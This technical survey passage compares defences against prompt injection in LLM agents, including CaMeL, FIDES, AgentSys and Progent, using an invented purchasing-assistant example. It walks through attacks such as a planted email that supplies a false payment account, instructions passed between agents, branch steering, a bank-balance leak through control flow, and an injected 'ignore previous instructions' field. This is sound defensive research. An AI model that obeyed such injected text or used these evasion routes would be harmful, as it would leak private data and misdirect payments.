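Suppose an employee asks the purchasing assistant to pay this month's invoice from Acme. In an invented and simplified version, the privileged model might write:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Acme", topic="invoice")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What amount is due?", email, Number)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account do we pay?", email, Number)
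prepare_payment(to=account, amount=amount)
```

The attacker has sent an email that appears to come from Acme. It gives 5521 as the new account and orders the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The interpreter now holds these values:

| Variable | Content | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | The attacker's message | From the mailbox, untrusted |
| `amount` | 900 | Derived from `email`, untrusted |
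| `account` | 5521 | Derived from `email`, untrusted |

The order to forward the mailbox fails because the program has no line that forwards anything. The privileged model wrote the program before the email was opened, and it never reads the email. The quarantined model reads the order but has no tools, and it cannot repeat the order in its answer because the interpreter accepts only a number.

The false account number gets further, since 5521 is a number and the program asked for one. When the interpreter reaches the last line, it runs the company's payment policy:

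```
def check_payment(to, amount):
    if source(to) != "approved supplier list":
        return BLOCK
    if amount > 2000:
        return ASK_EMPLOYEE
    return ALLOW
```

The tag shows that 5521 came from the email, so the policy blocks the payment.

As written, the program would also fail for a genuine invoice, because it always takes the account number from the email. The developer can fix this by giving the assistant a tool that looks up Acme on the approved list. The program then pays the listed account, whatever the email contains.

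The amount needs a different rule because only the invoice states it. A policy that blocked every value from an email would block every invoice, so this one accepts amounts up to 2,000. An attacker could still make the company overpay Acme, but any payment above that limit would need an employee's approval.

Without the policy, the interpreter would still prevent the mailbox from being sent out, but it would send the payment to 5521. If a developer installs CaMeL and writes no policies, the assistant's actions are fixed, but untrusted content can still change their arguments.

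### What CaMeL costs

Willison quotes the April 2025 version of the CaMeL paper as claiming that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In later runs, other groups got similar security results but found a considerable loss of utility.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 original attack cases succeeded against CaMeL's released code. Without attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw is a competing defence, and its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their tests, so the gap may partly reflect the set-up.

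*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a main agent assigns work on industrial equipment to four sub-agents. Across 112 tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate of all five models tested, by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better planning reduces the loss. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study, so the study is not fully independent, but that connection is unlikely to have led the researchers to exaggerate the loss.

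They configured no policies, so these figures measure only the utility lost by fixing the plan. Policies can add a lot to that loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL in AgentDojo's Banking environment and found that turning on its policy checks halved its utility. This matters for the purchasing assistant, which depends on a policy to stop payments going to the wrong account.

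CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence. According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is slow because the privileged model has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it after an error, and call the quarantined model whenever the program needs to read something.

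### What the guarantee assumes

A model can still be misled under CaMeL, but CaMeL guarantees limits on what the misled model can do. This guarantee depends on everything outside the quarantined model working as intended.

The user's request has to be free of hostile text, because the privileged model reads it directly. An employee who copies a paragraph from a malicious email into the request gives the attacker a way to influence the plan. Tool descriptions have to be trustworthy for the same reason. If the developer loads old memory entries into the privileged model's prompt, the model would read a false account number from last month's email as trusted text. Storing the entry with its original tag would avoid this, as long as the privileged model sees only the name of the variable that holds the entry.

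The interpreter must also track every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's does not. Their example concerns an agent that can see a secret bank balance. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > 10000:  tmp = False
if tmp:              rich = False
if rich:             send_email("The balance is high")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if a line that depends on the secret changes that variable. With a high balance, the third line sets `tmp` to False, so CaMeL marks `tmp` as secret. The condition in the fourth line is then false, so `rich` stays True and unmarked. Because the last condition contains no marked variable, the interpreter sends the email. With a low balance, `rich` becomes False and no email goes out. The recipient can work out whether the balance is above 10,000 from whether the email arrives.

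A second leak comes from the loop that restarts CaMeL after a failed attempt. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret. One fact may not matter much, but enough repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

An outsider's email cannot add these lines to a program that the privileged model wrote beforehand, so an attacker cannot directly use the first flaw against the purchasing assistant. But the flaw shows that CaMeL's rules need a proof as well as tests, and CaMeL's makers called formal analysis a crucial direction for further work. Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and used a proof assistant to prove that its tracking catches every such flow except those a programmer explicitly allows. An agent they built in LLMbda completed about as many Banking tasks as CaMeL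 did without policy checks. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, so a proof about information flow does not rule out everything that a benchmark counts as an attack.

### When one agent writes another agent's task

CaMeL's original design covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL separately in each agent does not make a multi-agent system safe, because the task that one agent writes for another is a weak point.

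In their experiment, a user asks a main agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One sub-agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Another sub-agent sends messages. All three agents run CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and the main agent's program contains a line like this:

```
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
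```

The main agent's privileged model never sees the summary, but the interpreter inserts it into the sentence, and the messaging agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request. The messaging agent's privileged model reads the planted instruction as trusted text and adds a line to its own program that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. The other two agents' programs do not change.

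Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The same loss occurred when the purchasing assistant wrote account 5521 into a task for its sub-agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence another agent's plan. The proof assumes that a user can ask for work in which one agent passes on what a tool returned.

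Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each task into a message and a set of variables. For the purchasing assistant, a call might look like this:

```
website_agent(
    message="Check the website of the supplier in 'name'.",
    variables={"name": supplier_name}
)
```

The sub-agent's privileged model reads only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. Each variable keeps its tags when it moves to the other agent. The sub-agent's program can use the supplier's name without the privileged model reading it.

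To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several sub-agents and ran 949 attack cases on each model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
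| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only about nine attacks got past the separately protected agents, and all of them used boundary laundering. There were probably so few because AgentDojo's attacks weren't designed to exploit it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help, but none of the attacks were adaptive.

On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced success by an average of 3.2 points more than ordinary CaMeL did. Multi-CaMeL applies to systems where each sub-agent has one parent and starts each task afresh. Agents that share a memory or keep their conversation history would need further rules, because old messages may contain untrusted text.

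### Tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected a fixed plan to limit an email assistant very little, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what outsiders write. But in the later tests on industrial tasks and on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, most failures on legitimate tasks came from committing to a plan too early. The result of a tool call would show that the agent needed another action, which its program did not include.

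The purchasing assistant could easily have the same problem. Acme's email might say that the invoice is on a customer website, or that it replaces an earlier invoice that contained an error. An ordinary agent would open the website or look for the earlier email. Under CaMeL, the assistant can do so only if the privileged model included that step in its plan before the assistant read the message.

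The privileged model also needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, since its program must process results the model will never read. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output to every tool. This is a small, one-time task, but sub-agents still sometimes returned data for a nearby period when they could not find data for the requested one, and the main agent's program used it without detecting the difference.

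A program can prepare for some surprises with conditions, such as "if the invoice is on the website, open the website". These conditions depend on untrusted text, so an attacker can influence which branch the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. It describes an agent that operates a computer through the screen and plans for many possible situations before it looks. This guarantees that a website cannot add a new action to the plan, but the website can still disguise a malicious advertisement as a cookie notice. If the plan includes closing such notices, the agent may click on the advertisement. The attack does not break the guarantee, because the plan already permits the click.

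*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that restricts what the agent may do in different parts of a task. It is hard to know in advance what a website allows. Automatically generated maps of websites contained every operation the agent needed in only 18 of 25 tasks. If the agent enters a branch that nobody anticipated, it may still have permissions meant for another part of the task. It is still unclear how a planner that cannot see the screen should recover from an unexpected state. The main alternative is to let the agent revise its plan and use labels to restrict it as it goes.

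### False summaries, policies and approvals

A fixed plan does not stop false information from reaching the user. If the employee asks for a summary of Acme's email, the quarantined model may write that Acme has changed banks, and the controller will display the sentence. The employee may then enter 5521 by hand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem in recruitment, where a CV containing an injection could make the quarantined model overstate a candidate's years of experience but could not alter the other candidates' scores.

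Text sent to other people carries a further risk. If a quarantined model has private information in its prompt when it drafts a reply, an injection could make it hide that information in the draft using invisible characters. A person reading the draft on a screen would probably approve it, but a policy on who may receive data from the private sources could stop the reply.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's makers acknowledge is a burden for users. The policies must be strict enough to stop attacks without blocking legitimate work. Willison considered CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't simply add more AI, but he was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them difficult himself after two decades of work on application security.

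Developers often deal with the second problem by asking the user to approve a blocked call. If this happens many times a day, people start to click "yes" without reading. Even a careful employee may not be helped by a message asking whether to pay Acme at account 5521, because it matches the email in front of her. To check the number, she would need to phone Acme on a number she already has. The request becomes more useful if it also shows that the account number came from an email and is not on the supplier list. CaMeL's tags make this possible.

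### Do mainstream products use these designs?

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a spring 2026 article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. He called the designs promising but advised companies to rely for now on measures such as isolating the agent and limiting its access to passwords.

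His statement soon needed a qualification. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced a quarantined model and variable references for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft labels the feature experimental, and developers have to switch it on. Once on, it replaces untrusted tool results with variable names by default, and the main model can call the quarantined model to read the contents.

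Microsoft has brought the dual-model pattern into a mainstream toolkit, but unlike in CaMeL, the main model still chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing the whole program first. The toolkit uses labels to decide which calls to allow, and it treats output as trusted if the developer forgot to label the tool that produced it.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a command line, has also gained an experimental option. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, it labels tool results and checks the labels before certain calls. The option covers only some of the tools that connect the agent to GitHub, and it doesn't fix the agent's plan in advance either.

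Google has used the idea differently in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that approves or rejects each action the browser's agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so the page cannot inject instructions into it directly. Parker writes that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design. However, Chrome's main planning model still reads the page before choosing the next action. An injection can therefore change the plan, and the second model has to detect from limited information that the new action doesn't serve the user.

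Among the products described here, McKerchar's claim is therefore still correct for the complete design. Microsoft has released one of the design's main parts for developers to try, and Google has borrowed the idea of a model that attackers cannot reach directly. Neither company's system fixes its whole plan before it reads untrusted content.

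## Can rules outside the model protect an agent that has to keep changing its plan?

Rules outside the model can protect such an agent against the actions they cover, because ordinary code can check each tool call just before it runs, whatever plan led to it. The agent can then revise its plan after every email or web page it reads. However, simple rules make the agent less useful because they block most consequential actions once it has read a stranger's text, and some methods that restore its usefulness use a language model in the security decision again.

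### Labels and the check before each call

Information-flow control is an established computer security technique in which code labels each piece of data and updates the labels as the data moves through a program. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, using two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. For the purchasing assistant, an email from outside the company is untrusted. The company's bank balance is trusted, but only certain employees may see it.

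When a program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. This operation is written ⊔, so trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the combined label keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

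Ordinary code can track exactly which inputs went into a result, but nobody can reliably do this for a sentence that a language model writes. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that everything in the context influenced it. If the model reads messages with labels ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ, its output gets the label

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

One untrusted email is enough to make the whole output untrusted, even if the model ignored it.

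Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against its rules. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a tool to send information only to people allowed to read it. On its own, the second rule would not stop an injection from steering the agent, but it would limit what the agent could leak. Neither rule depends on recognising the injection, so rewording it does not help an attacker.

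### Labels on the prompts an agent writes

Delimiters failed on generated prompts because they were part of the text and disappeared when the model rewrote it. Labels are stored outside the text, so rewriting doesn't remove them. For example, the assistant gave its sub-agent the task "Check this supplier's website before we pay invoice 12 to its account, 5521." Nothing in that sentence shows that the account number came from an email. But the email was in the assistant's context when it wrote the task, so the code gives the task the email's untrusted label, whatever its wording. The sub-agent then starts with an untrusted context, and so does every call that reads its report.

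The same rule covers plans, summaries and memory entries. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, whatever a tool writes to storage takes on the label of the call that wrote it, so a false account number would still be labelled untrusted a month later. A real system has to store the label with the entry, and an agent that keeps its memory in plain text files would lose the label.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a programming system that uses such labels to give sub-agents more freedom than the dual-model pattern, in which the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. In this system, a sub-agent may keep using tools after reading a page from, for example, phony.com. Its integrity label then records phony.com as an influence, and the program stops with an error if the sub-agent tries to write somewhere that requires the user's level of trust.

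Labels also let an agent change its plan. Suppose the email from Acme says that the invoice is on Acme's customer website. A surprise like this can stop an assistant with a fixed plan. The table shows an invented run in which the assistant has labels but no fixed plan.

| What the assistant does | Its context afterwards | Decision of the policy engine |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the employee's request | Trusted | None needed |
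| Finds and opens the email | Untrusted | Allow, because reading changes nothing |
| Writes a new plan and opens the website | Untrusted | Allow, if the web request contains no private data |
| Asks a sub-agent to compare the invoice with the order | Untrusted, like the sub-agent's | Allow |
| Tries to pay account 5521, given on the website | Untrusted | Block |
| Tries to pay Acme's account on the approved list | Untrusted | Block |

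The assistant adapted to the website, and the false account number did no harm. But the policy engine also blocked the correct payment, because the assistant decided to make it after reading untrusted text.

### How labels end up blocking everything

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, in which each piece of data picks up every label until the labels no longer distinguish anything. It also happens with confidentiality labels. Suppose an agent reads one document meant for Ana and Ben, another for Ben and Carla, and a third for Ana and Carla. No reader is on all three lists, so the agent isn't allowed to send its next sentence to anyone, even if it is only "The meeting is on Friday."

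Costa and colleagues added labels and policies to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and tested it on AgentDojo. With no attacks present, the share of Banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

One way to reduce over-labelling is to narrow what influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues in which a program looks for a smaller set of messages that produces a similar answer, then has the model answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model read less to produce it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes "soft" labels, which estimate how much information an output carries about each input. Soft labels should block less, but the estimates can be wrong, so a policy based on them would lose some certainty. The paper also suggests digital signatures. For example, documentation signed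 by a known maintainer might justify a less restrictive label than an anonymous web page.

A program can also deliberately relabel data after a check. If ordinary code finds that an account number in an email matches the approved list, it can mark that number as trusted. The new label is only as reliable as the check. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted once a prompt injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Any malicious text the detector missed would also be marked as trusted.

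### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) to avoid the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. It is the basis of the experimental feature Microsoft added to its Agent Framework in May 2026.

When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If a field would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Other fields remain visible, so the model might see when an email arrived but not its text. In Willison's original design, the main model saw none of the content.

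The main model can use a hidden value in three ways. It can pass the variable to another tool without reading the value. It can have the value revealed, which makes the context untrusted. Or it can send a question about the value to a quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable, and the main model can require the answer to have a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Software enforces the type by limiting the quarantined model to tokens that fit it.

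A policy may then treat a revealed "yes" differently from a revealed paragraph. Both are untrusted, but a single word chosen from a short list cannot contain an instruction to forward the mailbox. With FIDES, the purchasing assistant could handle the missing invoice as follows:

1. It finds Acme's email, and FIDES hides the body in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model where the invoice is. The permitted answers are "in this email", "on the supplier's website" and "somewhere else".
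3. It reveals the answer, "on the supplier's website", and changes its plan.
4. It looks up Acme's web address and account number on the company's approved list, which is trusted.
5. It opens the website, and FIDES hides the page. The quarantined model extracts the amount as a number.
6. It prepares a payment of the hidden amount to the listed account.

This works only if the payment policy accepts a decision based on one answer out of three, and an untrusted amount up to some limit. An attacker could still send the assistant to the website unnecessarily or inflate the amount up to the limit, but could not add a tool call of their own or change the account.

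The protection weakens as the assistant reveals more answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from three items about 1.6. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a policy that accepts such answers should also limit their number. Fixing an answer's type also doesn't make the answer true, so the assistant in this example takes the account from the list.

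### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that the agent's tool calls do not copy secrets to places where the attacker can read them. More precisely, let g be the combined effect of those tool calls on stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets. Then g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same to someone who can read only public data.

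It does not cover what an attacker can learn from the agent's choice of tool calls, as in the bank balance example that exposed a flaw in CaMeL. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because a stricter rule would stop the agent from using almost any public tool after reading a secret.

Garby and colleagues object that the guarantee is weakest where programs can easily base decisions on data, because an attacker can then use those decisions to extract secrets efficiently. Their own proof, for a language called LLMbda, allows for the randomness of language models, whereas Costa and colleagues' proof assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. The LLMbda guarantee still doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from whether a program finishes.

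FIDES protects an agent's actions to the extent its policies specify, if the labels are correct and the user's request and the tool descriptions contain no hostile text. The labels are a weak point in practice. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone could have shared it more widely. They marked as untrusted every kind of field that AgentDojo's attacks use. That is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but a company cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use.

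### FIDES in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with one fixed attack, in which the attacker knows the names of the agent's tools. On GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent. With FIDES and its policies switched on, the researchers counted no successful attacks. AgentDojo's scoring reported three, all in the Slack environment, but the researchers rejected these after reviewing them by hand. In one Slack task, for example, the benchmark counts an attack as successful even if the policy engine blocks the tool call. With the policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from revealing hidden text and then obeying it.

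The table shows the share of legitimate tasks completed without attacks.

| Environment | Unprotected, GPT-4o | Labels and policies only, GPT-4o | FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | FIDES with policies, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

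Hiding untrusted text helped in every environment except Travel, where the policies already allowed most tools in an untrusted context. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used the variables more skilfully than GPT-4o, and newer models may do better still.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent when both used o1, but they measured this with the policies switched off, when FIDES doesn't stop all attacks. With the policies on, FIDES completed an average of about 61% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

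Much of the loss in Banking comes from the tasks themselves. The researchers classified 43.8% of Banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of Workspace tasks, as ones where the agent has to read a tool's result before it can decide what to do next. Many Banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. An agent that must keep changing its plan will meet many such cases.

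An agent may also guess when information is hidden from it. In one Banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, because the context was still trusted.

The tests leave two gaps that matter for the purchasing assistant. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested did not enforce fixed answer types, so the results do not show how well that feature works. The payment policy checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted and ignored the labels of the arguments. Under that policy, the assistant could pay account 5521 if it passed the number from the email to the payment tool in a variable. To stop this, a developer would have to apply the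 stricter rule from Costa and colleagues' formal model to the account number.

### Finer tracking of influence

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) concludes that an agent can do harm because of what influenced it, even when no single text looks dangerous. Several 2026 systems therefore try to track influence more precisely. One of them, Agent-Sentry, checks whether untrusted sources affected the arguments of sensitive tool calls.

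*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for influence that passes through paraphrases, the agent's decisions and memory entries from earlier sessions. Cai and Wen report that it traced the route from an untrusted source to a tool call much better than FIDES on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. However, NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help a company find out afterwards how the false account number reached the payment form, but it does not block the payment.

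*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that aims to prevent privacy leaks while the agent runs. When the agent opens an email or document, code outside the model logs which private records it contains. Before any text goes out, a checker compares it with all the records the agent has read, to catch paraphrases and coded references as well as direct copies. The paper claims that this guarantees confidentiality because the agent cannot influence the code. That seems too strong for the comparison, which relies on a prompted checker that could miss a well-disguised reference.

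### AgentSys and its isolated workers

In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) keep untrusted text away from the main agent without tracking labels. They point out that an injection in an ordinary agent's context gets another chance to work at every later step. In their tests on an undefended agent, attacks on four-call tasks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the injected text arrived in the first round and 15.38% when it arrived in the second.

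In AgentSys, the main agent never reads a tool's raw output:

1. The main agent chooses a tool and states what information it wants back, for example an amount as a number and a due date as text. It does this before it sees any result.
2. A short-lived worker agent reads the raw output and fills in the requested fields. It does not receive the user's request or the main agent's history.
3. If the worker needs another tool that could change something, a second model called the validator decides whether to allow the call. The validator sees the user's request and a list of earlier calls, but no tool results.
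4. If the validator refuses, another model deletes text that looks like instructions from the tool's output, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. The main agent receives the completed fields and decides what to do next. The program discards the worker's context.

The main agent can therefore change its plan after every result. If a worker reports that Acme's invoice is on a website, the main agent can send another worker there.

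Wen and colleagues ran AgentSys and several other defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 0.00% |
| Progent | 63.42% | 7.17% |
| DRIFT | 58.48% | 1.29% |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |
| AgentSys without validator or cleaning | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| AgentSys without isolated workers | 62.49% | 8.62% |

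On ASB (Agent Security Bench), a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, 4.25% of attacks succeeded against AgentSys. On AgentDojo, its utility was less than one percentage point higher than the undefended agent's. That difference could easily be chance, but the result does suggest that isolation need not make an agent less useful. The main drawback was the computing power required. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and CaMeL used over seven times as many.

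The isolated workers provide most of the protection, since removing them raised the attack success rate far more than removing the other two components did. The validator mainly preserves utility. When Wen and colleagues removed it and cleaned every tool result instead, attacks succeeded only 0.18% of the time, but utility dropped to 50.85%.

### Why the AgentSys results are not a proof

Wen and colleagues say that only values that have passed a schema check reach the main agent. A schema describes the fields and types that an answer may contain. In the detailed design, however, the code checks only that the answer is valid JSON, a common data format, and not that it has the requested fields or types. The worker, a language model that reads the attacker's text, is only instructed to follow the schema, so an injection could cause it to add a field that nobody asked for.

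Developers could fix this with a few lines of code that reject any answer not matching the schema. But a field that allows free text can still contain an injection. Wen and colleagues give the example of a name field that contains "Alice" followed by an order to ignore previous instructions. If the main agent obeys, no later check stops it, because the validator examines only the workers' tool calls. A false account number would pass the schema check even without an injected instruction, because it fits the requested field.

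Wen and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks. In the first, they wrote an injection that told the worker to add an extra field to its answer, which raised the average attack success rate across AgentDojo's four environments from 0.78% to 1.43%. In the second, a language model repeatedly revised the injections, and the average reached 2.06%. In the Banking environment, the second attack succeeded in 6.94% of cases, compared with 2.78% for the fixed attack.

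These results suggest that a narrow channel between agents is hard to exploit. But the defence's developers designed the tests, and the attack success rates could be higher with a stronger search or a different model. The design of AgentSys also provides no guarantee comparable to that of FIDES, which with a strict payment policy would block any payment to an untrusted account, whatever the email said, as long as its assumptions held.

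A developer could combine the two approaches by labelling every value a worker returns as untrusted. The main agent could still read a short text field and change its plan, but doing so would make its context untrusted, and a policy engine could then block risky actions.

### Permission rules and who writes them

Permission languages take a simpler approach. They ignore where a value came from and specify which tool calls the agent may make, and with which arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe such a language. A simplified set of rules for the purchasing assistant might be:

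```
allow find_email       when sender == "Acme"
allow look_up_supplier when name == "Acme"
allow prepare_payment  when to in approved_accounts
                        and amount <= 2000
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Developers can also write "forbid" rules, which take priority over "allow" rules. When Progent blocks a call, it normally tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else. A payment to 5521 fails because the account isn't on the list, whether the number came from an email, a memory entry or a sub-agent's report. Progent can apply one set of rules to a whole group of agents, so a sub-agent given an injected task gains no extra permissions.

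People have to write these rules, and a single set that covers every task would permit too much for most of them. An assistant that sometimes sends reports needs an email tool, but it shouldn't be able to use that tool while paying an invoice. Progent therefore has a language model write a separate set of rules for each request. The model writes the first set before the agent reads anything from outside, so an email cannot influence those rules.

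None of the three rules above lets the assistant open Acme's website, so the rules have to be updated if the plan changes to include it. The model that writes the rules has to read the email to learn that the assistant needs the site, and the same email may contain an injection asking for permission to pay 5521. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such an update could loosen the rules by mistake. It also points out that people make errors when they write rules by hand.

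That criticism seems to address an earlier version of Progent, because the current one includes a check for exactly this problem. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a set of rules P allows. When the model proposes new rules P′, an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together, tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If so, the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked, and Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve them first. Shi, He and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion. In the example, both the website and a payment to 5521 would need approval, and the person deciding would have to tell the legitimate request from the malicious one.

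The property does not guarantee that a smaller set of permissions is the right one. Suppose the first rules allowed payments to any account. An injected email could then lead the model to restrict payments to account 5521 alone. The solver would accept this as a reduction, even though the new rules block Acme's real account and leave only the attacker's. The first rules therefore have to be strict about anything valuable.

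Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the model that writes the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility changed little on either benchmark. In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. This makes the low rates more impressive, but they depended on the model's judgement when it wrote and updated the rules, not on monotonic confinement.

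With rule updates switched off, 2.5% of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion of them, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not face constant requests. Wen and colleagues' higher attack success rate of 7.17% for Progent may be due to their weaker model or to a different version of the software.

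Shi, He and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks while approving every expansion. One told the rule-writing model to allow all tools, another asked it to permit whatever the attack needed, and the third used an automated attack program called AgentVigil. The attacks raised the attack success rate only slightly. As with AgentSys, these were the developers' own tests, and they measured how well one model resisted particular injections.

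Progent also lets a company add fixed rules that the model cannot override. The company could forbid payments to accounts outside its approved list and let the model decide which emails and websites each task requires. An injection might trick the model into allowing an unnecessary website, or lead a tired employee to approve it. But the assistant still could not pay account 5521, because neither the model nor the employee's approval can change the payment rule.

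## How should someone building such an agent choose protections and test them?

The developer should first list what the agent could do if an attacker controlled it completely, then remove as many of these abilities as the task allows. Defensive wording in the prompt should come last, because it can make harm less likely but cannot limit its severity. Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker protection than it seems, because people who see many requests soon approve almost all of them.

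The purchasing assistant can read the mailbox, open websites, write to its memory, start a sub-agent and prepare payments. An attacker in control of it could leak the company's correspondence by having the assistant open a web address that contains it, plant false notes for later sessions, or get money paid to the wrong account. None of these harms depends on how the injected text is worded, and each needs its own protection.

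### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb help with this first step. The lethal trifecta, seen earlier in EchoLeak, is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the third element is very common, because any tool that calls an outside service, loads an image or shows the user a link can carry data to an attacker. GitHub's official connector for agents had all three by itself, since it could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing what it had found there.

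Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | A: untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | B: private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | Communication with the outside | C: communication with the outside, or any change of state |
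| Harm it addresses | Theft of data | The most serious results of injection, including unwanted actions |

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, either through a person's approval or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, an attacker wants to make an email assistant forward the inbox. The developer can let the assistant read email only from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from real data (removing B), or require a person's approval for drafts to untrusted recipients (restricting C). An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

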